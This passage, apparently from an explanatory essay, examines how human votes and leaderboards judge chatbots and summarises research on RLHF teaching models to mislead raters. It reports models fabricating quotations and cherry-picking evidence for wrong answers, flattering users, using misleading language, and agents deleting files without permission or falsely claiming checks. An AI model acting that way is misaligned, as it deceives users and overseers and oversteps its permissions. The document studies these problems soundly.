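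Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. As with length, the correction may remove some real quality, because better answers may also tend to sound more positive.

In the invented example, a perfect correction would give the result expected if A and B wrote in the same style. They would split the unchecked votes evenly, so B's win rate would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.3c). A would lead by about 108 Elo points if raters checked every pair and by about 10 if they checked a tenth of the pairs. The models would tie if raters checked none.

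Style control can reveal a preference for grounded answers that the effect of style had hidden, but only if some voters acted on that preference. The regression uses only the votes and the features analysts give it, so it can't reveal an error that neither the voters nor the analysts noticed.

Adding a grounding label to the regression as another control wouldn't help either, because the regression would then estimate how the models would compare if they were equally well grounded. That would remove any credit A had earned for better grounding. People who run a leaderboard and want to reward grounding have to measure it separately and then decide how much it should count, as FACTS Grounding does by disqualifying ungrounded answers.

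Controlling for length doesn't reward grounding either, because it treats extra details from the source in the same way as invented ones.

### Careless votes and current leaderboards

Some votes contain almost no information about either answer. To see how much such votes matter, Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models, replaced some with random votes, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

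| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, one of three models rose five places, another fell five, and the third didn't move. The researchers chose the models arbitrarily, and the three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their scores were less certain than those of more common models. The experiment is a good reason not to take small differences in rank seriously. The researchers say they have no way of estimating what share of real votes are random, and the experiment doesn't show that it is 10%.

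Random votes are also a milder problem than votes that consistently ignore the source. They shrink the differences between models' scores but don't favour either model, so with enough votes the ranking should stay the same. Dishonest votes are worse because they all favour one model. When 10% of votes went to a chosen model regardless of its answers, each of the three models chosen this way rose at least four places.

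Readers can't always tell from a win rate alone whether some raters voted carelessly or checked the answers. In the invented example, B's win rate would fall from 70% to 68% if a tenth of the votes were random, and to 67.9% if raters checked a tenth of the pairs.

Arena (formerly LMArena) has added several protections. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter, introduced in September 2025, that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns to exclude arbitrary votes. A person who always prefers the longer answer would probably pass this filter, because that pattern is common and not random.

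In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. The ranking now corrects for both. Correcting for position is safer than correcting for length, because an answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality.

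The Search leaderboard, where grounding should matter most, doesn't control for style by default. Arena chose this in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and said it would study the effects. The changelog shows no reversal by late October 2026. It also lists no correction, on either the text or the search leaderboard, for factual accuracy or for whether cited pages support the answers.

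Scale AI controls for style in its Showdown ranking. After people vote, the site suggests that they continue with the model they chose. This gives them a practical reason to choose well, but it would help a model that is pleasant to talk to as much as an accurate one.

Arena has also started to rank models on evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces or have to correct the agent. In October, Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which agents worked for real users. The index covers failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have performed checks.

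This is closer to measuring honesty than a preference vote is, because an agent can lose credit for a false report even if the user liked it. But it covers only what agents do and what they say about their own work, so it doesn't measure how often the citations from models on the Search leaderboard support their claims.

### What happens when chatbots learn from the votes?

All of this assumes that the models stay the same while people judge them. In practice, developers train models on votes and similar feedback and try to do well on leaderboards. Critics have complained that companies can test many versions privately and publish only the best one. LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain from this is small, around 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as new votes arrive. It also said that any larger gain has to come from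 a substantial improvement in the model.

A higher preference score shows improvement if "improvement" means that voters like the answers more. Whether the answers also become more accurate is a separate question, which Wen and colleagues tried to answer by measuring people's mistakes in judging a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback.

In the main task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In a second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers had found to be a fair approximation of how people judged programs.

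They then hired 35 people from the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers about passages. These raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage on the screen. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Unlike most voters, they had both a source and a reason to use it. The students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

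| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often raters approved, in percentage points | Rater error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

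The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Raters approved more answers after training, but correctness hardly improved. For the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites this figure in calling the apparent gain an illusion.

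Lower effort doesn't explain why raters made more mistakes. They used the full three minutes per passage in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters also got worse (71% and 76% in the two passage conditions, and 90% for programs), so the result doesn't depend on a few raters who were easily misled.

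After training, the flaws in the model's arguments were harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer but ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and backed up wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. In one case, it made up quotations with economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In other cases, it picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a rater who looked them up would have found them.

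The raters had three minutes per passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Reading an average passage in that time would have meant reading more than 1,200 words a minute, so the raters could only skim or search. Even before training, their error rate was about 41% to 43%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study therefore shows how well people check in a hurry, which is probably how most voters check, if they check at all. People with an hour per passage might have done much better.

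Suppose every rater in the invented example checks every pair, but catches ungrounded answers only as often as the raters in the first row of the table rejected wrong ones (about 53% of the time before training and 30% afterwards). B's win rate would then rise from 59% to 64%, or by about 36 Elo points, without any improvement in its answers.

The main objection is that the researchers trained the models without the information needed to judge or produce correct answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code for the passage task and finds that the reward model was never given the passage, so it couldn't score answers by whether the passage supported them. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer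 the question. Training could therefore make its answers more convincing but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, and they didn't repeat the experiment with human raters.

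*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long document for every answer. They add that many companies also shorten long texts because they can't afford to train on them. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned none of this and presented its training as standard practice.

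The critics are right that the experiment can't show what ordinary training does, since a competent developer would try to give both models the necessary information. But the flaw makes the experiment more relevant to source-checking, because a reward model without access to the passage is much like voters who never open it. Training against that reward model produced arguments that persuaded people without being more accurate. The corrected version is encouraging because, once the passage was available, training against a reward model built from ordinary votes no longer kept answers from becoming more accurate. Both models got the passage at the same time, so we can't tell how much access mattered for each.

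The objection is weaker against the programming result. The code also cut off around a third of the programming problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, that result came from a reward for passing easy tests, not from votes.

Later work has found similar side effects with other measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test where an assistant discussed products for sale, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression.

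Answers can also win votes by agreeing with the user, which does not make them more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that training for preference sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

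An invented detail in a clear and helpful answer is much harder to notice than flattery, which is easy to recognise once people complain about it. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check their model by reading a few sample answers can be misled in the same way as the raters.
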